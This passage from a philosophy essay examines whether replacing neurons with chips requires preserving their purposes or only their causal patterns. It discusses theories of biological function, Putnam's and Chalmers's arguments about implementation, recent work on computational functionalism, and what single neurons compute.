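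This objection is right about the individual frog, whose cells grew before it had caught anything. The selected-effect theorist can answer that eliminating bad plans affects which plans remain. Frogs with the genes for these cells are common today partly because of what the cells did, and Millikan's definition requires only that. The marine vacuole is a harder case, and a defender would probably say that it has lost its old function or acquired a new one.

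### Flies, food, or small dark things

Even if selection does create functions, it may not determine what the frog's cell is supposed to signal. When such cells helped earlier frogs, they fired at something that was a fly, food, and a small, dark, moving object all at once. In those cases, any cell that fired at the food also fired at the small, dark, moving object, so selection could not favor one response over the other. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in *A Theory of Content* (1990) against philosophers who hoped to derive the meaning of brain signals from evolution.

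One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask which property of flies made the difference. If flies had contained no nourishment, frogs would have gained nothing by catching them, which favors "food". If flies had been pale and motionless, the cells would never have fired, which favors "small, dark and moving". Both properties are needed to explain why the cells spread, because the cells responded to small, dark, moving things and so helped frogs get food. "Fly" is a weaker candidate, since a beetle would have triggered the cells and fed the frog just as well.

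Selected-effect theorists disagree with one another. In other writings Millikan has favored food, because the frog's leap benefits it only if food is there. Neander has favored small, dark and moving, because those are the features the cell can respond to and the ones physiologists cite when they explain how frogs catch prey.

The answer affects what counts as a mistake. The cell fires when a magnet drags a black disk across the hemisphere. If the cell's function is to signal food, this is an error. If its function is to signal small dark moving things, the cell has worked correctly, and the frog is misled only because the laboratory setup moves inedible objects the way prey moves.

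A defender can reply that a part may have several functions, one inside another. The heart contracts, which moves blood, which feeds the tissues. Likewise, the cell fires at small dark things, which helps the frog aim its leap, which gets it fed. This reply accounts well for the cell's effects, but it doesn't settle what the signal is about. If the history leaves more than one candidate and scientists choose the one that suits their explanation, then their interests do help to decide what the cell is for. This supports the assignment objector only slightly, because the same history rules out most other candidates, such as warming the retina, whatever anyone's interests are.

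### Selection within one lifetime

Brains do many things that are too recent for evolution to have shaped, such as reading, which is only a few thousand years old. A neuron that helps an adult recognize printed letters can't owe its existence to ancestors who read well, so it would have no function in reading under a theory that bases functions only on natural selection.

Selection also happens inside a single brain. A young brain forms more synapses, the junctions between neurons, than it will keep, and activity affects which of them last. In the developing visual cortex, connections from the two eyes compete for space, and if one eye sends no useful signals, connections from the other take over much of its territory. Whole neurons, and perhaps groups of neurons, undergo similar competition, though the evidence is strongest for synapses. A synapse that outlasts its rivals in this way is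 there because of what it did. If that is enough for something to have a function, the neurons of someone who can read can have functions that no ancestor's neurons had.

This process does not require an observer either, and the theory still allows for failure, since a synapse that survived because it passed on a certain signal may later stop doing so. Selection within a lifetime and selection by evolution can also imply conflicting functions. In drug addiction, the brain may retain connections because of the reward they bring, so they work properly by the standard of lifetime selection but badly by the standard of evolution. A theorist then has to say which history determines a neuron's function, or accept that a neuron can perform one function by failing at another.

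The extension also loosens Millikan's definition. Frogs have descendants that copy their cells, but synapses don't obviously have offspring; they only persist or disappear. Hard stones on a beach also outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. A defender of the extension needs to add something, perhaps that synapses compete for a place on the same cell, so that one survives by displacing another.

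### Functions from the analysis of a capacity

Cummins offers a theory of function that ignores history. To explain how a factory makes a product, an engineer breaks the work into simpler tasks and shows how workers and machines carry them out in order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of their activities the explanation cites. On Cummins's general definition, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of some capacity of a system, if the part can do F and the analysis correctly explains the capacity partly by citing that ability.

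The frog's retinal cell fires when something small, dark and moving enters its patch of the visual field. Its fiber ends at a particular point in the tectum, the part of the brain that receives signals from the eye, and cells there help to steer the leap. In an analysis of how frogs catch insects, the retinal cell's function is to respond to small dark moving things. Whether those things are flies matters to explaining why leaping benefits the frog, but not to explaining how it leaps in the right direction. So the causal-role theory avoids much of the puzzle about flies and food, although an ecologist explaining how frogs stay fed might describe the cell differently.

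Observers therefore have a say, since they pick the capacity to be explained, but whether their analysis of it is true depends on the facts. Cummins also restricts which analyses count. On a careless reading of his definition, making noise would be a function of the heart, because the heart's beat explains the rhythm of the noise that the whole circulatory system makes. He answers that an analysis is more worth giving the simpler the parts' abilities are than the system's, the more they differ in kind from it, and the more complex the organization linking the parts is. Explaining a big noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria, while explaining a leap at a fly by cells that fire at curved edges does well. Cummins grants that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between systems whose parts have functions and systems whose parts don't.

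Cummins's theory gives a weak account of failure. On his definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so the frog's poisoned cell doesn't have the function of signaling. A neuroscientist can note that the cell differs from those around it, but this doesn't amount to calling it broken. Millikan adds that the theory assigns functions to things with no purpose. An analysis of the water cycle would cite the fact that clouds produce rain, but clouds aren't for anything. She thinks Cummins explained what it is to function *as* something, rather than what it is to have a function. A causal-role theorist can accept this distinction, because Cummins never set out to explain purposes. Both theories may be inadequate for working neuroscience. Neander's *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017) argues that explanations of how brains operate use both a minimal notion of function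 and a notion of normal, proper function, and that Cummins's original definition captures neither.

### Functions from self-maintenance

On a selected-effect theory, a part's function depends entirely on what earlier parts did. Mossio and colleagues find this odd and look for purposes in an animal's present organization instead, because biologists who name a function seem to be describing the animal in front of them.

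They start with a candle flame, which helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence by keeping the temperature high enough for combustion, melting and vaporizing wax, and drawing in oxygen. They call this loop "closure". The flame has no parts with functions, though, because everything in it contributes to a single pattern. An organism makes many structures that contribute in different ways. In a cell, for instance, the membrane keeps chemicals concentrated, while DNA serves as a template for proteins. By their definition, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organism, the organism produces and maintains the part, and the organism contains other parts that make other contributions.

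The frog's cell has a function under the organizational theory because its firing leads to meals that keep the frog alive, and the living frog supplies the cell with oxygen and sugar. If the cell stops firing while the frog still maintains it, the cell is malfunctioning. The organizational and selected-effect theories can give different results. Suppose keepers blindfold a frog permanently and feed it through a tube. Its cells still have the function of detecting prey under the selected-effect theory, but they have lost it under the organizational theory because they no longer help keep the frog alive.

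Mossio and colleagues think that closure yields norms without an observer. A system must behave in a certain way to keep existing, so the conditions of its existence set the standard for its parts. Saborido and Moreno go further and hold that life brings norms that embody objective values. Searle's complaint about the heart applies here too, since it is true that the cells *ought* to fire only if someone counts the frog's persistence as a goal. A selected-effect theorist can avoid this by treating "supposed to" as shorthand for a fact about ancestors. The organizational theorist needs persistence to matter now, and it is less clear that physics and chemistry can make it matter. The theory also has trouble with reproductive organs, which do little to maintain the animal that has them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these belong to a larger self-maintaining system of successive generations,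 but they admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

A neuron's role in an animal's life depends heavily on what it is connected to, but the discussion so far has treated its function as built into the cell. In the frog's tectum, the four groups of fibers end in four separate layers, and each layer forms a map of the retina. A fiber's firing helps the frog leap in the right direction only because the fiber ends at the right point on the map. When Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibers grew back to their original regions and layers.

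Researchers have changed the connections in young mammals, and the role changed with them. Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur reported the best-known case in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). In newborn ferrets, they cut the input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibers from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes.

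When the animals were older, the team showed them striped patterns at different angles and measured activity in the rewired cortex. Many cells responded best to lines at a particular angle, about as selectively as cells in the visual cortex do. Cells with similar preferences also clustered together, as they do in the visual cortex. But the map of preferred angles was less orderly than in the visual cortex, and the long-range connections between clusters fell between the patterns found in the two normal areas.

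In the same year, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether rewired ferrets could use these signals. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light, using lights that the normal side could detect. They then presented lights in a region where only the rewired side could detect them. The ferrets went the way they had learned to go for light, although their vision in that region was less sharp than normal.

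The function of a cell in the rewired cortex depends on the theory. Evolution selected this tissue for processing sound, so by evolutionary history the cell seems to be doing something other than its function. If the cell kept its synapses during development because of how they responded to visual signals, selection within the ferret's lifetime gives it a function in vision. On Cummins's theory, it has a visual function once someone analyzes how the animal finds the light. On the organizational theory, it has one provided that finding things by sight helps keep the ferret alive.

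A cell's type and ancestry are a poor guide for a surgeon deciding what its replacement has to do. The irregular map and the poorer vision suggest that function depends partly on the tissue itself, not only on its connections. Still, a chip designed to do what auditory cortex is for would leave a rewired ferret unable to see with that part of its brain.

### Why a chip does not need the neuron's purpose

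Suppose a surgeon replaces one of the frog's bug detectors with a new kind of chip. No earlier chip of this kind ever helped a frog to eat, so the chip cannot have inherited a proper function. But if the surgeon means it to signal small dark moving things, then by Millikan's definition that is its derived proper function. This function comes from the surgeon's mind, as Searle thinks the functions of artifacts do. Millikan would add that intentions have their own proper functions and histories, so her theory can explain the observer too.

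Under the organizational theory as it stands, however, the chip has no function, because the frog doesn't produce it. Mossio and colleagues classify things that sustain an organism without being its products, such as oxygen and food, as useful rather than functional. They leave artifacts for later work, but their current definition implies that if chips replaced all of a patient's neurons, no part of the patient's brain would have a function, even though the patient might still be talking about basketball.

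One of Millikan's own examples shows that an organ can lack a purpose and still work the same way. She imagines that scattered molecules come together by chance to form an exact double of you. Because the double has no ancestors and nothing made it, on her theory its heart isn't for circulating blood and its eyes aren't for finding its way. Some readers think this refutes the theory, but Millikan accepts the result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. On either view, the heart still beats and the eyes still guide the double. Neander likewise concedes that selected functions lack the relevant causal power, although she thinks physiologists need to mention them. A neighboring neuron reacts to the neurotransmitter that reaches it, regardless of the history of the cell that released it.

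If the replacement argument required each new part to have the old part's history, the surgeon would fail even with a perfect living neuron that had formed by chance, so silicon would not be the cause of the failure.

History may matter more to Pylyshyn's version of the argument, which was about meaning. Millikan bases her account of what thoughts are about on proper functions, and she sees no reason why people's intentions shouldn't depend on historical facts that they can't detect by introspection. It seems to follow that a newly formed double, however fluent, would mean nothing by its words. Pylyshyn found this sort of conclusion astonishing when he drew it from Searle's view. A patient whose neurons the surgeon replaces one at a time has a stronger claim to mean something than the double does, because the patient's words and habits have a past and the surgeon built the chips to carry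 them on. A theory of what thoughts are about doesn't by itself imply anything about whether a headache would fade.

Faults are a bigger problem than missing history. A chip that did only what the cell is *for* would correct any defect in the original, like the chip that never takes part in a seizure. If one of the frog's detectors falls silent for a second after every bright flash, a faithful replacement has to fall silent too, even though the frog then misses a fly. That chip would be a faithful copy even if it had come together by accident and had no purpose.

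A selected-effect theorist can therefore reject the premise that nothing has a function until an observer assigns one, in which case the assignment objection fails as a claim about every kind of function. This helps the replacement argument only if its premise can be stated without mentioning purposes, in terms of functional organization, the pattern of causes in which the neuron takes part. The surgeon doesn't need to settle the dispute about flies and food. A chip that recognized real insects and ignored the black disk on the magnet might count as an improvement by one theory and a failure by another, but it would be the wrong chip either way because the original frog leaps at the disk.

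## Does the argument need purposes, or only patterns of cause and effect?

A functionalist can answer the assignment objection without a theory of purposes by restating the replacement argument to avoid the word "function". For every sequence of signals that might reach the cell, the surgeon's chip must send the signals that the cell would have sent. Whether it does so doesn't depend on what the cell is for. The recordings from the frog's retina were the same whether the cells were described as "net convexity detectors" or "bug perceivers", and an engineer working from those recordings would build the same chip under either description.

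According to this reply, the assignment objection conflates two senses of "function". The objector means what a thing is for, while the surgeon means what a cell does under given conditions. Searle can't easily reject claims about function in the surgeon's sense, since he counts the heart's pumping as an intrinsic fact.

The objector can answer that describing "what a cell does under given conditions" requires several decisions. Before writing down a rule for a neuron, observers have to decide where the cell ends and which influences count as inputs. They also have to decide which voltages count as the same state, because the voltage across the cell's membrane varies continuously. If they can decide these things however they like, they are assigning the cell a pattern, just as they might assign it a purpose. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how much follows from a free choice of states.

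### Putnam's seven minutes

Putnam did as much as anyone to establish functionalism in the 1960s, but he later turned against it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out Putnam's argument in detail before replying to it.

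Putnam takes a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, so that over seven steps it runs ABABABA. He then takes any physical system, say the rock, between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps reaching the rock, so he assumes it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s₁ cover all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ those of the second, and so on.

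| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Putnam's grouping | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | a | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | b | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | a | A |

The trick is in the third column. Putnam defines a as the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and b as the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Under these definitions the rock goes through abababa, and if a stands for A and b for B, it has run the machine. The same method works for other machines. For one that runs ABCABCA, we would group s₁ with s₄ and s₇.

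If this were enough for having a functional organization, the premise of the replacement argument would be true but useless, because even filling the patient's skull with gravel could preserve the patient's organization. Putnam extends the result to machines with inputs and outputs, claiming that anything with the right outward behavior realizes the machine, which would reduce functionalism to behaviorism.

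Searle made a similar claim in his 1990 address. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he argued, would be running any program, including any program in the brain.

We can easily overlook how much depends on the grouping. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* points out that someone who knew the right mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the correct picture. But they would need a list of which rock state goes with which picture, and they would have to know the pictures already to write it.

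### What the table leaves out

Chalmers objects that the table records only what happened. One might also object that a is just a collection of unrelated states, not a real state of the rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule out states like a.

A machine's rule "A leads to B" also means that if the system were in A, however it got there, it would go to B. On Putnam's table, the rock is in state a at 12:00 and state b at 12:01. But if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have been slightly cooler, and perhaps in a total state that appears nowhere in the table, and so in neither a nor b. The rock went from a to b only because of that day's weather. Putnam argues that the rock's state in one minute does determine its state in the next, given the influences that reach it during both.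 Chalmers replies that Putnam can't use the influences in the second minute, since those are what could have been different.

Chalmers also requires the rule to hold for transitions that never come up. The ABABABA machine goes through both of its transitions, so it has none of these, but suppose we add two states, C and D, each of which leads to the other. A machine that starts in A will never reach them, but they are still part of its rule. Nothing in the table corresponds to them, and Putnam's method doesn't specify what the rock would have to be like to be in C. The method copies the machine's trace, the record of a single run. Chalmers compares this to a videotape of his life, which would go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

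On the original table, the rock fails because its transitions are unreliable, and on the enlarged one it also fails because some transitions are missing. Chalmers then shows that a system can easily remedy both failures. It needs a clock, a part that runs through a sequence of states whatever the conditions, and a dial, a part that stays where someone sets it. A diver's watch with a rotating ring has both. With the ring in the first position, the successive positions of the hands can stand for A, B, A, B, and with the ring in the second, they can stand for C, D, C, D. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never happen. With enough positions, such a watch implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

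Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only run through fixed sequences of states. Adding inputs isn't enough either. One machine might output zero for every number, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it meets all the conditions so far for implementing the second.

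Chalmers excludes spurious implementations by placing a requirement on a system's parts. In the automata he thinks suitable for describing minds, each state is a list of the states of several components, as in his definition of functional organization. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the transition rule holds for every combination of component states.

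The earlier system of two relays, left and right, is enough to show the difference. Under a steady input, the left relay stays on while the right one switches on and off, so the pair alternates between two states, like Putnam's machine.

| Left now | Right now | Right next | Occurs again and again under steady input |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | yes |
| on | on | off | yes |
| off | off | off | no |
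| off | on | off | no |

Putnam's grouping matches a rock to the first two rows. To implement the pair of relays, though, the rock would need one region for the left relay and another for the right. Changing the first region while leaving the second alone would then have to produce the results in the last two rows. With Putnam's grouping, nobody could make that change, because "left on" and "right off" would both refer to collections of states of the whole rock. Each additional two-state part doubles the number of combinations, so 300 parts have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

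Chalmers admits that his conditions are still imperfect. They allow some absurd systems in which every part keeps a complete record of what every part has done. A three-part system of this kind would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size within 100 steps, so such systems could not exist in practice, but he would like a principle that excludes them. His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move a variable from one place in memory to another. This is a bigger problem for a brain simulated on one computer than for the surgeon's patient, whose chips each have their own place.

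Some critics doubt that transitions which never happen can matter to experience. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a 2002 rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop falls back on the claim that any open system follows an automaton's trace for a limited time. If following a trace were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences. Chalmers mentions a related argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a system changes what the system would have done but not what it does, and it is hard to believe that this would change anyone's experience. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that experience depends on organization. It doesn't support the assignment objection, however, because blocking a connection changes the system rather than just redescribing it.

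### Symbols and voltages

Searle expected a reply like Chalmers's. He thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that required causal relations among the program's states, could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar. But he thought it would miss a deeper problem, that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By syntax he meant the symbols that a computer handles, such as 0s and 1s. In his view, the voltages in a computer are 0s and 1s only because people treat them as such, just as an object is a screwdriver only because people treat it as one.

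In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) illustrate the point with a single electronic gate, an example borrowed from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues. The gate outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, since its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, and nothing about the gate favors either reading. Bishop and Nasuto grant that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings, but say that what a circuit computes still depends on which voltage someone counts as true. They conclude that computation can't be the basis of consciousness.

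A technician can replace the gate without knowing whether the designer meant it as AND or OR, because any new gate that gives the right voltages will work. Similarly, a surgeon can replace a neuron without knowing what its firing stands for, because a chip that fires when the neuron would have fired affects the neighboring cells in the same way. Searle may be right that nothing is a symbol without an interpreter. That would damage a defense of the replacement argument that relied on the mind being a program, but the argument itself doesn't require neurons to compute anything.

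Chalmers accepts that descriptions are observer-relative, but only in the weak sense that people choose which of a system's many automata to talk about. Whether the system implements a given automaton is still a matter of fact.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, revived the dispute in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. He argues that computation always requires a "mapmaker", a living, experiencing agent who sorts continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. He distinguishes discretization from alphabetization, which people tend to confuse. He regards discretization, such as a transistor settling at 5 volts and staying there, as purely physical. Alphabetization is treating that voltage as one symbol out of a fixed set, which he thinks only a mapmaker can do.

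His main example is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. The laws of physics determine the series, but someone could read it as a melody, the same melody backward or a stream of stock prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one reading correct. He also points out that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but doesn't change the computation, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol.

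Lerchner infers that functionalists have the order wrong. They think physical processes give rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. In his view, physical processes give rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can those beings assign symbols to concepts and compute. Explaining the mapmaker by computation is therefore circular, because computation already requires a mapmaker. The assignment objection is the same charge, applied to functions.

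The melody example has the same weakness as Putnam's table because it concerns only a single run. Two devices could produce the same series of voltages, one by playing back a stored list and the other by using each voltage to produce the next. If an experimenter forces the third voltage to a different value, the fourth stays the same in the device that plays back the list but changes in the other. Either series can be read as a melody or a list of prices, but the devices respond differently under any reading.

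The example of 2.0 and 2.1 volts also gives Lerchner less support than it seems to. If both voltages are well above the level that switches the next gate, the gate switches in either case and the difference has no further effect, whether or not anyone is there to interpret it. Lerchner considers a similar view, defended by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, and replies that sorting stable states into a particular alphabet still takes a mapmaker. He is right that someone has to choose the names, but at least in this case, which voltages count as the same state depends on their effects on the rest of the circuit.

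Lerchner also applies his argument to neuron replacement. He writes that a chip that "perfectly mimics only the electrical firing profile" of a neuron preserves a map that someone has drawn from outside and removes the metabolism that experience requires. He calls the result "causally inert". But the surgeon's chip can't be inert, since it has to make the neighboring cells fire. Lerchner himself says that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, which is a physical cause. His claim that experience requires metabolism could still be true, but it belongs to the difference objection, and the argument about mapmakers doesn't support it.

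### Labels, boundaries and grain

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept everything Lerchner says about labels but deny that the rest of the argument follows. They propose two criteria that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for explaining consciousness.

The property must be independent of labels, which means it stays the same when someone renames a system's states and variables without changing how the system behaves. Ma and Kanai compare it to the shape of a triangle, whose angles stay the same when someone swaps the x-axis and the y-axis. A logic gate's pattern of responses meets this requirement, but "computes AND" does not, because it becomes "computes OR" when 0 volts is relabeled from "false" to "true".

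The property must also consist in a causal organization in which the system's variables constrain one another and the system responds in characteristic ways when someone intervenes to change one of them. A recording fails because altering one moment of it leaves the later moments unchanged. A lookup table, which stores the right answer to every input, also fails. The bending metal strip in an old thermostat reacts reliably to heat, but it has only one variable at the level of detail that explains the bending, so that variable has no others to constrain.

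A small network that stores patterns can pass both tests. If an experimenter disturbs one node slightly, the network returns to its previous pattern, but a larger disturbance moves it to a different one. Ma and Kanai don't suggest that such a network is conscious. They intend their criteria only to exclude properties that depend on an interpreter.

They then separate three choices that a scientist makes in describing a system:

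1. Labels, such as calling a voltage "1" or a series of voltages a melody.
2. The boundary of the system, the variables that describe it, and the interventions to consider.
3. The grain, or how finely to distinguish the states of those variables.

When we describe a system, only the labels are arbitrary, because an experiment can show that we chose the wrong variables or interventions. Suppose a neuroscientist treats two groups of cells as one unit and predicts that stimulating any part of it will make an animal turn left. If stimulating half of the cells makes the animal turn right, the division into units was a bad one. No experiment could show that "unit 7" was the wrong name. Ma and Kanai think Lerchner goes wrong by treating the choice of variables and interventions as one more choice of alphabet.

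This reply seems right as far as it goes, but Ma and Kanai make a large concession. They say that a system's own dynamics can determine the grain only after someone has chosen the boundary, the variables and the interventions, and they offer no principle by which the system itself would determine those.

The concession matters when a surgeon replaces a neuron with a chip. If an experimenter releases neurotransmitter next to the chip, it responds as the neuron would have. If the experimenter adds tetrodotoxin, the poison in puffer fish, the chip keeps working, whereas the neuron would stop firing because the poison blocks channels in its membrane. So whether the chip and the neuron have the same organization depends on whether poisoning counts as a relevant intervention. How each responds to the poison is a matter of fact, but anyone who includes or excludes poisoning has to give a reason.

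Bishop and Nasuto think that choices of this kind make a mapmaker necessary again. They point out that two different physical systems with the same computation share an abstract type, and they claim that someone has to identify which systems belong to it. But two stones that each weigh a kilogram also share an abstract type, and they would balance on a pair of scales even if nobody were watching.

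### How free can the mapping be?

A harder problem for Ma and Kanai comes from research on artificial neural networks, in which scientists can intervene on every part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a precise test of whether a detailed system L implements a simpler model H. The test needs one map, τ, from states of L to states of H, and another, ω, from interventions on L to interventions on H. For every intervention i that the map covers, it requires that

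τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the simple model. This condition is demanding, and Putnam's table falls far short of it.

Yet it isn't demanding enough by itself. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that applies if any mapping is allowed, however contrived. Suppose a network gives the right answers to some task, is large enough, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next. Then, for every algorithm that gives those answers, there is some mapping under which the network implements it. The mappings are so complicated that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find them in experiments, even though they knew the mappings existed. In principle, though, the problem Putnam raised for single runs returns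 for whole patterns of response to intervention.

So a functionalist has to restrict the mappings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, a follow-up by Kanai and Ma, requires that the grouped states be the system's own, meaning that they make a difference to how it behaves when someone disturbs it. But the contrived groupings also make a difference under interventions designed for them, so this also needs something like Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. Geiger and colleagues instead propose that a good mapping should predict how the system will respond to inputs that nobody used to find the mapping. They add that what makes an explanation good depends on people's goals, which helps the objector's case, although whether the predictions come true doesn't depend on those goals.

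The replacement argument needs less than a general theory of implementation. The surgeon doesn't have to find a mapping between a brain and an unrelated object, because the operation supplies one. Each chip replaces a particular neuron and connects to the same neighbors. If someone takes the chip out and puts the neuron back, with converters where its neighbors are now chips, the rest of the brain should carry on as before. Nobody could make that exchange with Putnam's state a, because it is a grouping of moments in the history of a whole rock.

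The grain is harder to justify. Some measures would select it from the system's own transitions, and Ma and Kanai mention one called effective information, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has developed. It measures how much knowing a system's current state reduces uncertainty about its next state, when the system is put into each of its states equally often. For example, a system might have four states. From any of the first three, it moves with equal probability to any of those three, and from the fourth it always returns to the fourth. If all four states are kept apart, the measure is 2 − ¾ log₂3, or about 0.81 bits. If the first three are treated as one state, it rises to 1 bit, because each of the two resulting states always leads to itself. The coarser description is therefore more informative by this measure, and this follows from the transitions, whatever anyone calls the states.

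But we would need a theory of consciousness to explain why experience should go with the most informative grain. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, uses a different measure, and Ma and Kanai accept that different measures can select different grains in the same system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats asking at what level consciousness arises as asking which coarse-graining captures the structure that matters to it. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine behavior, which ensures that the patient goes on talking but doesn't show that nothing finer matters to what the patient feels. The pattern of firing among a person's neurons exists whether or not anyone describes it, but so does the pattern of ions crossing each membrane, and a chip can preserve the first without the second.

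## What does a neuron do that a replacement might have to copy?

A chip that preserves a neuron's firing but ignores its ions is a good replacement only if the ions do nothing that matters beyond their role in firing. Neuroscientists can investigate much of this question by measuring what else a neuron does to the cells around it.

In the simplest picture, the one behind Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, a neuron does very little. It gives each input xᵢ a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold θ:

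output = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

If that were all, the surgeon's chip would need only a list of weights and a threshold.

### Timing and local spikes

The formula leaves out time. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* reports that in one part of the hearing pathway, the electrical pulses, or spikes, last only about 0.2 milliseconds, and a fiber's ending can carry several hundred of them a second. Cells farther along the pathway compare signals from the two ears, which a sound reaches less than a millisecond apart.

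Timing also affects learning. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo controlled the order in which pairs of cultured rat neurons fired. The synapse between them strengthened when the sending cell fired first, by no more than about 20 milliseconds, and weakened when the order was reversed. A chip that sent the right number of spikes slightly late could therefore leave its synapses with neighboring neurons at the wrong strength.

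Neurons also do more than add up their inputs. Most inputs arrive on dendrites, the neuron's branching fibers, and inputs that arrive close together affect one another. One reason is the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only if neurotransmitter is present and the voltage nearby has already risen. Several neighboring synapses can therefore set off a local spike that lasts for tens of milliseconds and may or may not make the whole cell fire. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reviews simulations in which a human neuron could produce about 25 of these spikes independently at the same time, and a rat neuron about 14. Some human dendrites spike in response to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, which no single weighted sum with a threshold can do.

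A local spike in a dendrite can affect other cells even if the neuron doesn't fire. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that some dendrites release neurotransmitter when they spike, although these spikes rarely reach the cell body. A chip that released neurotransmitter only when the whole cell fired would omit this local release.

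### How large a network can predict one neuron?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron's input-output rule is by training artificial networks to reproduce it. They used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of excitatory neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulated cell had the shape of a real neuron and 12 kinds of ion channel. They sent random excitatory and inhibitory signals to synapses all over its dendrites, and trained the networks to predict from the same signals whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

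Beniaguev and colleagues first tried a much simpler simulated neuron, which sums its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes well. For the detailed simulated neuron, the simpler networks they tried failed, but one with seven layers and 128 channels per layer succeeded. It scored 0.9911 for predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. When they removed the current through the NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.9913, so most of the extra depth was due to this one type of receptor. The journal version, published a year later as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

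Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since a smaller network might do as well. The figures therefore don't mean that a neuron contains seven layers of anything. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the team's results hardly improve beyond four layers, and counts 9.2 million adjustable numbers in the seven-layer network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a model, with components based on those of real neurons, that matches a simulated layer 5 cell with only a few thousand such numbers.

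A network that scores 0.99 can still get far more than 1 percent of spikes wrong. In the test on the simple neuron, the chosen setting produced false alarms in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds in which the neuron was silent. That comes to about two false spikes a second, and the neuron fired only 2.1 times a second. Many of the false alarms were probably real spikes that the network placed a few milliseconds early or late. Timing errors that small might be harmless in some circuits but not in the hearing pathway.

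The results are partly encouraging for the surgeon. The rule linking a neuron's inputs to its spikes is complicated, but an ordinary computer can learn it and run it several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. However, the simulated cell had fixed synapses, while living neurons change with use. The network also had to match only the cell's spikes and the voltage at its cell body, and living neurons affect one another in ways other than spiking.

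### Signals that bypass the synapse

Gap junctions are pores that join the insides of two neighboring cells, so current can flow from one to the other with almost no delay. Physiologists detect them by injecting current into one cell and recording the change in voltage in the other. In the cortex, they are common among certain inhibitory neurons. In mice that lack the protein that forms most of these pores, such neurons lose nearly all this coupling and synchronize less well. A gap junction also passes on voltage changes too small to cause a spike, so if a replacement chip sent only spikes, its neighbors would lose a signal they had been receiving.

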